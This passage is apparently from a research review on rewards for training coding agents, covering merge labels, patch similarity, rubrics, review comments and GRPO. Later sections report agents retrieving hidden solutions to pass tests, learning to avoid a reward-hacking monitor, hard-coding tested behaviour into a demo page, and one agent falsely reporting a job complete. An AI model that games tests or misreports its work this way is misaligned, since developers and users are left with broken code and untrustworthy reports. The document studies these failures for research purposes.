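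Such a model could learn misleading patterns. In Qi and colleagues' data, the median description is 271 words for rejected fixes and 97 for merged ones. This is because projects merge Codex's work more often, and Codex writes very short descriptions while Copilot and Devin write long ones. For each agent separately, description length made no detectable difference to whether a fix was merged. A model that had learned the overall pattern would still reward brevity. GRPO wouldn't cancel this out, because attempts at the same task can have descriptions of different lengths.

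A lack of response from maintainers would also distort the reward. Devin itself closed 37 of the performance fixes with a standard message about inactivity, and 26 of those 37 have no human comment. A reward of 0 would teach the agent that these patches were bad, when maintainers may not have decided anything about them. It would be better to leave them out of training.

Even where someone decided whether to merge, the reward could reflect only what that person noticed. A reviewer can see in a minute that a patch is short and tidy, but has to run the code to learn whether it is faster. An agent trained on merges would therefore have a stronger incentive to make its changes look reasonable than to make them work.

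### Comparing patches within a project

Qi and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses merges as a measure of quality should compare patches within the same project. In the invented example, unwanted patches were merged more often than wanted ones when the two projects were pooled. Comparing within each project corrects this error. The relaxed project merges wanted patches 20 percentage points more often than unwanted ones, and the strict project 50 points more often.

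This comparison covered the 74 projects that had both merged and rejected performance fixes. The differences in description style disappeared, but one difference in the code remained. In 50 of the 74, deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes than in rejected ones. This suggests that maintainers prefer fixes that replace existing code to fixes that add a new mechanism beside it. That preference is plausible, and an issue is unlikely to state it.

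They then formed 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. Claude Opus read the descriptions and parts of the code without being told the outcomes, and chose which fix it would merge. In 33 of the 40 pairs, it chose the fix the project had merged, often because the other added unnecessary machinery or was harder to read. Merge decisions therefore seem to reflect differences in the code when the project and agent are the same. The 33 out of 40 result may be too high, because the model could have seen these pull requests in training, and some merged versions may include corrections from review.

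The method would exclude most projects, because only 74 of the 502 with closed fixes had both outcomes. The two fixes in a pair also address different problems, and a project may have merged one because its problem was more urgent. METR's design avoids this by showing maintainers several patches for the same issue without saying who wrote them, but it takes far more of the maintainers' time.

Comparing patches within a project also can't correct a maintainer's mistake. If the owner of wavesurfer.js had rejected another Codex fix that worked, the comparison would still rank the broken one they merged above it. To catch the mistake, someone would have to run both patches and show the owner the results before asking which one to merge.

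## Patch similarity, rubrics and review comments

Training an agent takes far more attempts than maintainers could review, so researchers have looked for graders that draw on maintainers' knowledge but take less of their time.

### Similarity to the merged patch

The merged patch reflects decisions that the issue leaves out, including those the developers reached in discussion, so comparing the agent's patch with it is one way to reward tacit intent. SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains models this way. The model receives an issue and the full text of the relevant files, reasons about the problem and writes its changes. An answer in the wrong format earns −1, and any other answer earns a score between 0 and 1 for its textual similarity to the merged patch. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes this as a rule-based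 reward that replaces running the code.

SWE-RL measures similarity with a standard Python tool. The tool finds the longest run of characters that the two patches share, then looks for more shared runs on either side of it. If M is the number of characters in all these runs and T is the combined length of the two patches, the score is

2M / T

Suppose an agent's patch is a good fix but handles the problem in a different function from the merged patch. If each patch has 60 characters and they share 24, the score is 48/120, or 0.4. A second attempt matches the merged patch except that it has "<" in place of ">". It shares 59 characters and scores 118/120, or 0.98, although it does the opposite of what the maintainers wanted. If GRPO compared only these two attempts, training would make the wrong one more likely and the good one less likely.

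In the scikit-learn case, a patch that deprecated the argument with a differently worded warning would lose only part of its similarity score, a smaller penalty than it would get from the hidden test. But a patch that showed the merged patch's warning to every user, including those who never pass the argument, might differ from the merged patch by a single condition and score higher than the reworded one. Incidental matches, such as the same variable name or comment, also raise the score. A patch loses points for lacking anything a reviewer thought of only after someone opened the issue.

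A model can still learn something from patch similarity, because good habits recur across many merged patches while accidental details vary. After training with SWE-RL, Llama 3.3 70B solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although its reward never involved running tests. This result shows how often the model's code worked, but is weak evidence of whether the patches suited the projects.

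*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares a reward based on the text similarity between an agent's patch and a reference solution with one in which a language model judges how close the two are in meaning. Training on the model's judgement gave better results. Text similarity tended to be unreliable below 0.5, while the model's judgement remained useful even when the code looked different. A language model can recognise that two differently written patches do the same thing, but it still compares the agent's patch with a single solution, so a good patch with a different design could lose marks.

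Good patches can look very different from the merged one. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, measured the similarity between agents' patches and the reference solutions to check whether agents had memorised them. It used the same Python tool as SWE-RL and included only patches that met all the benchmark's requirements. On refactoring tasks, these patches had an average similarity of 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that asked for new tests, the averages were only 0.14 to 0.18, so a similarity reward would have given most of those successful solutions very low scores.

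### Rubrics written by a model

A rubric can describe what a patch should achieve without requiring a particular solution. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository as it stood before the pull request and write a rubric for the task. The model could read the code and the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the merged patch or the project's history.

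The criteria fall into four groups. They ask whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids side effects such as weakened tests or needless new dependencies, and whether the code is likely to behave properly when it runs. Each criterion has a weight wᵢ of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then reads the patch without running it and decides whether it meets each criterion (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = 0). The score is

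S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A patch that meets criteria with weights of 3, 3 and 1 but misses one with a weight of 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

To test the rubrics, they generated 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and used several methods to choose one patch per task. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests, for patches written by two models.

| Way of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
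|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's overall verdict | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric closed 63% of the gap between random and perfect choice for the first model and 56% for the second. However, a choice counted as correct if the patch passed the hidden tests, so the experiment can't show that rubrics detect what tests miss. If two patches both passed, picking the one a maintainer would prefer would not improve the rubric's result.

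Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues separately examined disagreements between the tests and the rubric on 100 of the tasks. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classified the other 46% as being of little use, for instance because they demanded one particular fix or repeated another criterion. GPT-5 based these classifications on the issue, the merged patch and the hidden tests. A maintainer might have disagreed, especially about requirements that appear in none of those sources.

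The model that writes the rubric has mostly the same information as the agent that writes the patch. It can write a criterion for a requirement that can be inferred, such as the rule that any new code path to Tiktoken's encoder must include the repair for damaged text. It has no access to what the maintainers decided later in a pull request or never wrote down. For the scikit-learn task, it might well have required the unused argument to work, and every patch that deprecated the argument would have lost marks. When the code leaves a question open, a criterion that settles it is one model's guess, and another model is graded on whether it matches that guess.

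### Defective criteria and wrong verdicts

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI tried to reduce such errors. They told the model writing the rubric to include only criteria that any correct implementation could satisfy, and to give tests and changelog entries the lowest weight. This makes good patches less likely to be marked down unfairly, but it also means that breaking a convention lowers the score only slightly. A typical rubric has ten criteria. If the changelog criterion had a weight of 1 and the other nine had a weight of 2, an agent that forgot Jinja's changelog entry would lose 1/19 of the score, or about 5%.

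They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks with both passing and failing patches, a randomly chosen passing patch outscored a randomly chosen failing one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of the passing ones scored no higher than the average failing patch.

The merged patches provide another check, since projects accepted them. They scored 0.81 on average, but only 59 of the 500 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. A merged patch can lose marks because a criterion is unnecessary, the judging model made a mistake, or the patch has a real weakness. Gerek and colleagues did not separate these causes, so the scores don't show how many rubrics are defective, though their case studies give examples of the defects.

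One Django issue was a request to change the default permissions setting for uploaded files. Four systems submitted patches that made the same effective change as the merged patch and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. The criteria were the same for all four, so the judging model must have scored at least one patch incorrectly.

In another Django task, an agent fixed a problem with sorted database queries by removing a mechanism that other queries needed. The patch passed the tests but broke those other queries. One criterion required them to keep working, and the judging model correctly marked it as failed. The patch scored 0.08, against 0.96 for the merged patch. Most of that difference came from other criteria, some of which required the merged patch's method or led the judge to penalise behaviour that the agent had preserved. The patch deserved a low score, but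 a sound patch that used another method could have lost some of the same marks.

A third patch, for astropy, inserted a malformed line that stopped the code from loading, but still scored 0.94. The judging model only read the patch, and none of its verdicts reflected the fault, which a syntax check would have caught.

The rubrics also worked better on patches that resembled the merged one, even though the model that wrote them was given no information about that patch except how many lines it changed. Passing patches that resembled the merged one outscored failing patches 87% of the time, compared with 76% for passing patches written differently. The model may have memorised some of the merged patches during training, or its criteria may have favoured the most obvious solution. Either way, rubrics can bring back part of the bias towards one solution that makes similarity scores unreliable.

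Judging the patches again with the same rubric would not remove most of these errors. When Gerek and colleagues did this five times, the scores barely changed, but when they generated a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Training would probably use one rubric for every attempt at a task, so an unnecessary criterion would lower the scores of the same good solutions each time.

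### A rubric as part of the training reward

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, used rubrics to train agents. Their tasks come from bugs that a language model introduced into 77 open-source projects. A model writes the rubric for each task. Its criteria cover which files and functions to change, what kind of edit to make, whether the agent works methodically, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. A second model then gives the whole attempt a score s between 0 and 1. The reward combines this score with the test result:

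(1 − γ)s if the tests fail

γ + (1 − γ)s if the tests pass

Here γ is a fixed number between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.6, a failing attempt earns at most 0.4 and a passing one at least 0.6, so the rubric can never rank a failing attempt above a passing one.

This can discourage a bad patch that passes the tests, but only if the other attempts earn more on average. Suppose four attempts at a task all pass, three with a rubric score of 0.9 and one with 0.3. The three earn 0.96 each and the fourth earns 0.72, below the average of 0.90, so training discourages it. With tests alone, all four would earn the same reward and GRPO would get no training signal from them. But if two of the three better attempts had failed the tests and scored 0.5 on the rubric, they would earn 0.2 each. The average would drop to 0.52, and training would encourage the bad patch.

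The same formula does not correct for unfair tests. A good patch that fails because the tests require an unguessable name earns less than any patch that passes, no matter how high the good patch scores on the rubric.

Adding the rubric raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model, and from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Both also used about 10% fewer tokens. Each gain is about a dozen tasks out of 500, so chance could explain some of it. Hidden tests again decided which tasks counted as solved, so the results don't show whether maintainers would like the patches better.

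There is little reason to expect a large effect on tacit intent. The bugs are artificial, so maintainers never discussed how to fix them. Some criteria also concern how the agent worked, and a maintainer who receives a good patch has no reason to care how many steps it took.

### Criteria written by engineers

An engineer writing a rubric can include requirements that a model would not find in the repository. The refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas* average 17.4 criteria each, written by professional engineers. An agent passes only if it breaks no relevant tests and meets all the mandatory criteria, which include removing duplicated code, deleting what the change has made obsolete, and not breaking interfaces that other code uses.

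Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues compared eight models on refactoring tasks. Each model passed the tests on 60–80% of the tasks, but pass rates on the mandatory criteria were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Tests can confirm that a refactoring broke nothing without showing that the code improved.

Not all of that gap is tacit intent, because agents sometimes fail to follow stated requests too. In a task from k6, a load-testing tool, the instructions asked the agent to remove an old method, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method and left the old one in place. A criterion is still useful for catching this kind of failure.

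The benchmark's test-writing tasks provide a better example of a tacit requirement. Models usually followed project-wide conventions, such as the test framework, but often failed to use helper functions and patterns from the surrounding test files, which a careful agent could have found. The criteria on test conventions do not affect whether an attempt passes, so a training reward based on the same pass rule would give agents no credit for following those conventions.

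Three experts reviewed every task, and the researchers dropped any criterion that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This should remove most criteria that reflect one author's taste. It could also remove some of the project's genuine but unusual requirements, because outside experts may not know why the maintainers insist on them.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, includes criteria that go beyond the patch. Senior engineers wrote its 60 tasks, 38 of them in private commercial codebases, and its 1,287 criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria in the two highest severity levels. Of the 374 such criteria across all tasks, 54% concern something other than functional correctness, such as whether the agent checked its work, warned about a risk or reported honestly what it had done.

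In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, with 267 passing tests. But the app already had this feature, and the agent had seen the code for it. The rubric rewards an agent that points this out and asks what the user needs. Tests taken from a merged patch could hardly reward that answer, because it includes no patch.

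The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts. Each task is built around something a leading model had got wrong, so ordinary requests are probably easier. The engineers are senior but may not maintain the projects, and some criteria may reflect general professional standards more than what a particular project wants. The paper includes no real criteria, to protect the benchmark, but researchers can request access to the tasks.

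FrontierCode's criteria come from the projects' own maintainers, so they are more likely to represent those projects. According to Heiner and colleagues, its second version gives more weight to unstated requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and code.

A good criterion is useful only if the grader applies it correctly. In a trial with five tasks, two engineers agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts, and three AI graders each agreed with one of the engineers on 85% or 86%. These figures may overstate how well independent judgments agree, because the engineers saw the AI graders' verdict whenever all three graders agreed. The benchmark itself uses a different grader, GPT-6 Sol.

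Strict pass rules make such errors matter more. A *sudo L7* task has about six criteria that can each fail an attempt. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that an attempt met, and its errors were independent, it would reject 26% of perfect attempts. A wrong verdict affects a weighted average less, but averaging also lets a patch with a fatal fault score highly, as the astropy patch did.

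People can also improve a rubric that a model has drafted. Gerek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a judging model agreed more with human raters when it used a rubric that developers had corrected than when it used an unrevised one. The raters also used the corrected rubric, so some of that difference was inevitable.

### Review comments and learned preferences

A reward model can also be trained without written criteria. People compare patches, and the model learns to give a higher score to the one they prefer. This could capture judgments that maintainers find hard to put into words, such as whether a change suits the program's design, but only if the people comparing patches know the project.

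The preferences used to train coding rewards often come from sources other than maintainers. Masud and colleagues describe one method that takes its preferences from a reasoning model and another that builds artificial pairs from reference code. Han and colleagues trained their scoring model partly on pairs labelled by another language model. A reward learned in these ways reflects a model's labels or resemblance to an existing solution, so it contains a maintainer's knowledge only to the extent that those sources do.

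Review comments are closer to what maintainers want, because they explain what was wrong with a particular patch. A company could turn each comment into a criterion for new attempts at the same task. It could also train a reward model to prefer the revised version of a pull request to the version the reviewer criticised. Both versions address the same problem in the same project, so this comparison would avoid much of the bias in merge labels.

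Turning a review comment into a criterion takes care. A reviewer might write that a helper function belongs in another module. Another agent's patch may not contain that function, so whoever writes the criterion would have to state the underlying rule about where the project keeps shared code. They would also have to decide whether the reviewer was insisting on the change or only suggesting it.

In before-and-after pairs, the revised version may include something the reviewer thought of only during the review, and a reward model would learn to score the first version lower for lacking it. An author may also make an unnecessary change just to get the patch accepted.

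The absence of comments is even harder to interpret, because it may only mean that nobody read the patch closely. A reviewer may also stop after finding one serious fault and leave others unmentioned. A reward that treated every uncriticised line as approved would overrate code that reviewers had barely read.

Even a complete set of review comments would leave out much of what maintainers want, because pull request discussions tend to focus on low-level details. A reward based on comments would probably improve how an agent names things and uses helper functions more than its sense of where the project is heading.

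### How much weight to give the tests

Masud and colleagues recommend that agents fixing issues learn mainly from test results whenever a project has tests, and use similarity and learned preferences only as supplements. The advice has a sound basis, since tests run the code and don't depend on a model whose judgement may change with the next version. But the survey covers papers only up to December 2025, so it predates OpenAI's 2026 audits and the rubric studies described here.

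The advice works better for some tests than for others. In the earlier invented example, we can add a rubric to each of the two sets of tests. The rubric accepts 30% of unwanted patches and rejects 10% of wanted ones, and we assume its errors are independent of the tests' errors. A patch earns the reward only if it passes both the tests and the rubric. As before, J is 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the share of unwanted patches accepted and the share of wanted patches rejected.

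| Reward | Unwanted patches accepted | Wanted patches rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser tests | 40% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Looser tests and rubric | 12% | 14.5% | 0.735 |
| Stricter tests | 10% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Stricter tests and rubric | 3% | 55% | 0.42 |
| Rubric alone | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |

Adding the rubric to the looser tests helps a lot, because it catches many of the bad patches they accept. It adds little to the stricter tests, whose main error is rejecting good patches, and there the rubric would be a better reward by itself. The actual gain from combining tests and rubric would probably be smaller, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. A fault that is hard to test for may also be hard to see in the code.

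Tests should therefore determine the reward only where they check behaviour that is stated in the task description or clear from the repository. For tests that may enforce an incidental detail, the grader in *sudo L7* is safer. It uses the test results as evidence without being bound by them, so it can accept a working patch that fails only because a helper function has the wrong name. It can also run the code, which should prevent errors like the one in the astropy case.

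Rubrics should get the most weight where tests reveal little, such as whether a refactoring removed the old code or whether the requested feature already exists. Someone who knows the project should write or check the criteria, and failing one should be able to block the reward. If the criteria only add a few points to a passing score, an agent can ignore them and still earn most of the reward.

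## What training on an incomplete reward teaches

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise has become a standard recipe for training software agents. There is a simple argument that this recipe must lead agents to neglect much of what maintainers want. Maintainers want things that the tests don't measure, and training improves only what the reward measures. It also discourages agents from putting effort into anything else or taking risks for it.

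The claim about maintainers is well supported. METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper about training Alibaba's coding models, says that unit tests capture only a small part of what people intend. The evidence for the claims about training is weaker.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose an agent trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at the Jinja task and four pass. The rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every passing attempt gets an advantage of +1 and every failing one gets −1, whether or not it added the changelog entry that Jinja requires. If entries are equally common in passing and failing attempts, training doesn't push the agent toward or away from adding them.

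The entry may be more common among passing attempts, because a careful attempt is probably more likely both to pass and to include it. If three of the four passing attempts have an entry and only one of the four failing ones does, attempts with an entry average +0.5 and those without average −0.5. Training then strengthens the habit of including an entry, even though the reward doesn't measure it. More generally, training raises whatever tends to accompany success, as well as what the reward measures.

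Meeting other requirements makes passing less likely. Moving duplicated code into a shared module can break something, and reading a long contribution guide uses up steps when an attempt has a step limit. Suppose two of four attempts that do such extra work pass, while three of four attempts without it pass. GRPO gives each passing attempt an advantage of +0.77 and each failing one −1.29. Attempts with the extra work average −0.26 and the others +0.26, so training discourages the extra work. A penalty for long attempts could also discourage it, even if it never caused a failure. Without such a penalty, GRPO discourages the extra work only to the extent that it lowers the chance of passing.

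Suppose the tests require a detail that the description doesn't give, such as the wording of a warning, and one attempt in eight guesses it. That attempt gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, even though some of them may be just as good. If no attempt guesses the detail, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from the task. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the lucky attempt gets +0.875 and the others get −0.125, so the update is smaller but in the same direction.

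An incomplete reward can therefore leave a requirement alone, discourage work on it, or teach the agent to guess.

### A theorem about omitted goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best-known formal argument that omissions from a reward are dangerous. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one, but the machine's reward depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The machine keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as the limits allow.

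If this process settles, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

The lowest value might be tolerable, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually takes the person's utility below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

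They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 and the others at 7 (invented values), for a total of 16. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement can at first raise the total to 20, with all four at 5. But the reward keeps rising until revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to 0, which lowers the total to 14.1. Improvement early in training therefore doesn't guarantee that more training will help.

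The assumptions fit code only in part:

- Limited resources are a realistic assumption for work that competes with passing the tests for an agent's steps. They matter little for a changelog entry, which takes one edit.
- The theorems assume that the reward can always rise when a measured attribute rises. Within one task, a pass/fail reward stops at 1, so an attempt that already passes gains nothing by dropping a convention. The agent's average over many tasks can still rise, which leaves room for trade-offs until it passes nearly everything.
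- A missing changelog entry can do only so much harm. A security hole or lost user data could be far worse.
- The machine in the model optimises to the limit. Real training stops earlier and often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model.
- The reward in the model never changes, but companies revise theirs.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* was published at NeurIPS in 2020, and the conference's meta-review reports a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. One reviewer says the main theorem is roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. For code, the theorem is a good reason to worry about unmeasured requirements that take a lot of effort to meet and are dangerous to neglect, but it has little bearing on those that are easy to meet.

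Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, which pass-to-pass tests are meant to do for a project's existing behaviour. The other is to keep updating the reward to cover whatever the person currently values most relative to the resources it requires. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If a machine may destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain, the safest course in their model is to switch it off at once.

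### Training on details that nobody stated

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about flawed coding rewards. It audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in the SWE-bench format. Two AI models judged whether each check in the fail-to-pass tests was fair. When either model suspected that a check was unfair, AI agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the description and ran the tests on them. In 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks judged (55%), the tests rejected a fix that at least one model considered reasonable. Two of the researchers also reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without knowing the verdicts. They agreed that for 33 of these checks, neither the description nor the repository settled what the test required.

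One of these tasks, from the data analysis library pandas, closely resembles the scikit-learn case. The issue asks the project to deprecate passing JSON text directly to a function, and the hidden test requires the exact wording of the merged patch's warning. In one group of eight training attempts, every attempt added a warning. The two that reproduced the project's sentence passed, and four others failed only that test. Under the standard GRPO formula, the two that passed get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The reward is the same whether the model remembered the sentence from later pandas code in its original training data or chose the same words by luck.

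The other example comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test against them. The issue asks for one function to return long results in pages, but the tests also require this of a second function. Of 40 training attempts, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed both functions, and it was the only one to earn the reward. Moto's maintainers may well have wanted both changes, in which case the reward matched their intent but was unfair, because the agent had no way to tell that they wanted more than the issue requested. A habit of doing extra work would also annoy the maintainers of other projects.

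Tasks that the model never solves do little of this damage, because every attempt earns 0. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 57 of the 77 never-solved ones had unfair tests, but they supplied under 1% of the groups of attempts that the model could learn from. Another 85 tasks with unfair tests, which the model sometimes solved, supplied 19.5%. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but this doesn't remove the unfair tasks that it sometimes solves.

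Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on several sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. The table shows the average share of attempts that solved new tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
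| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave better results than training on the original ones on both benchmarks, though individual runs overlapped on each. On a separate set of 100 tasks, models trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. These results are consistent with wrong rewards doing more harm as training goes on. But the audited set also replaced nearly impossible tasks with hard ones the model could learn from, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

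The comparison is also more about fairness than what maintainers want. The audit repaired or removed a task if its tests required something the agent couldn't have found out, even if the maintainers had insisted on that requirement. Both benchmarks use tests for grading, and no maintainer reviewed the patches, so the higher scores don't show that the audited models write patches closer to what maintainers want.

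### Looking up the answer

An agent that can't guess a hidden detail may be able to find it in an existing solution. The Qwen Team reviewed the commands its agents ran during training and found that 4.3% of attempts retrieved some form of the solution. These attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it.

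It then trained a model with a monitor that penalised such behaviour, for example searching for the original pull request. After each stretch of training, a separate AI reviewer looked for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor solved 28.6% of tasks through a flagged shortcut and 40.2% without one. The model trained with the monitor solved 0.6% through a flagged shortcut and 60.5% without one. In the run without the monitor, the test score could keep rising while the number of legitimate solutions fell.

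"Legitimate" here means that the monitor didn't object. The monitored model had learned to avoid what the monitor detects, so some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. The study is still clear evidence that training on test results can teach an agent to seek the reward in ways its developers don't want, but it doesn't show that missing maintainer intent is the reason. An agent would gain by copying the merged patch even if the description were complete, though a test that requires an unguessable detail gives it more reason to copy.

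*The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking inevitable when a model is optimised against an imperfect objective for long enough. The monitoring result suggests that repeated corrections can at least limit the known forms of reward hacking.

Richer rewards can have the same weakness. When the Qwen Team trained models to write web pages, it tried AI judges that looked at the code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code because it raised their scores, although few maintainers would welcome that. A judge that operated the page in a browser gave better results, and the code stayed about the same length.

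### Work that the tests don't score

A direct test of neglect would track one unmeasured requirement through training. Zhang and colleagues come close with the requirement not to break existing behaviour, which few issues mention. They wrote extra tests for 143 of the audited tasks to catch such breakages. Models trained without these tests broke existing behaviour in about 19% of their passing patches on those tasks. That share stayed roughly constant throughout training, as one would expect if the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged breakages.

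Adding the tests to the reward made little difference. In the two runs that allowed a comparison, the models passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than models that had never trained on them. The extra tests caught only about a quarter of the known bad patches, and training lasted only 80 steps, so stronger tests or longer training might achieve more. The researchers mention a larger project, Arctic-SWE, which reported a gain from strengthening tests on 4,889 tasks, but with only one run per setting.

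There is stronger evidence that agents drop unscored work when they can see the score. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), Microsoft researchers asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. Some agents could run 222 tests as they worked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The tests operated a demonstration page, which was supposed to use the library.

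The six runs without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 used the tests and passed 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, however, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, then reported the job complete.

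Claude left out unscored work even in its better runs. It wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in every run without the supplied test suite and none in the six runs with it. It also stopped including the file needed to publish the library. Skipping its own tests may be sensible when an agent already has 222 good ones, but leaving out that file is not.

This wasn't a training experiment, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training. Unlike agents on SWE-bench tasks, these agents could run the tests while they worked. The instructions also explicitly asked for a reusable library, so that requirement wasn't tacit. But if agents drop a stated requirement that the tests don't check, there is little reason to expect them to be more careful with unstated ones.

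### Agents trained with richer rewards

Several teams have compared rewards based on tests alone with rewards that include some judgement of the work. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that tests can't filter out bad habits such as making errors and then fixing them. They built two sets of 500 successful attempts for a model to imitate. The first set only had to pass the tests, while for the second, another model also compared possible next steps against a rubric and kept the best. Imitating the second set led to fewer bad habits and a higher test score. The rubric covers how the agent works, including following a sensible workflow, gathering useful information, planning and avoiding errors, but doesn't cover what a particular project's maintainers want.

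Other studies have the same limitation. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model compare its own attempts at a task when they had the same test result, and rewarded better debugging. Test scores improved for both model sizes they tried. *Orchard* (2026) describes a rubric that gives 15% of its weight to whether a patch is small and addresses the root cause, and 85% to how well the agent checks its own work. Rubric scores rose during training, which shows that a model can learn such qualities when rewarded for them, at least as the judging model scores them.

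The Qwen Team used feedback closer to a maintainer's judgement. It collected 125,528 records of its company's senior engineers working with a coding assistant, and had a model label how they reacted to each reply. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive. About a fifth of the complaints were that the assistant had misunderstood the request. Training on these reactions improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The engineers were judging work on their own tasks, so their reactions probably reflected some tacit requirements, but the study doesn't separate complaints about those from complaints about ordinary bugs.

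None of these studies had maintainers judge whether the trained agents' patches were better, and none shows that agents neglect maintainers' intent because the reward omits it. Raghavendra and colleagues derive rubrics from exploring the repository but leave their use in training to future work. A direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same tests, adding checks of the maintainers' unstated requirements to the reward for only one copy. Maintainers would then review patches from both without knowing which copy wrote each patch.

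### Does the damage spread?

Some researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks will also behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, an independent experiment, Anthropic's researchers used real coding environments from the company's training, along with extra training on synthetic documents, and found strong, consistent misalignment beyond the coding tasks.

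The independent experiment used only reinforcement learning. Its model learned to exploit rewards in some situations and occasionally found new exploits in unfamiliar ones, but it didn't become misaligned more broadly. This milder result suggests that the other study's extra training on documents may have contributed to the broader misalignment there, though the two studies could differ in other ways.

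Both studies are about agents that exploit a faulty grader. An agent that omits a changelog entry because training never rewarded one isn't exploiting anything, so Anthropic's result isn't evidence about the effects of incomplete task descriptions.

### Reasons to expect less harm

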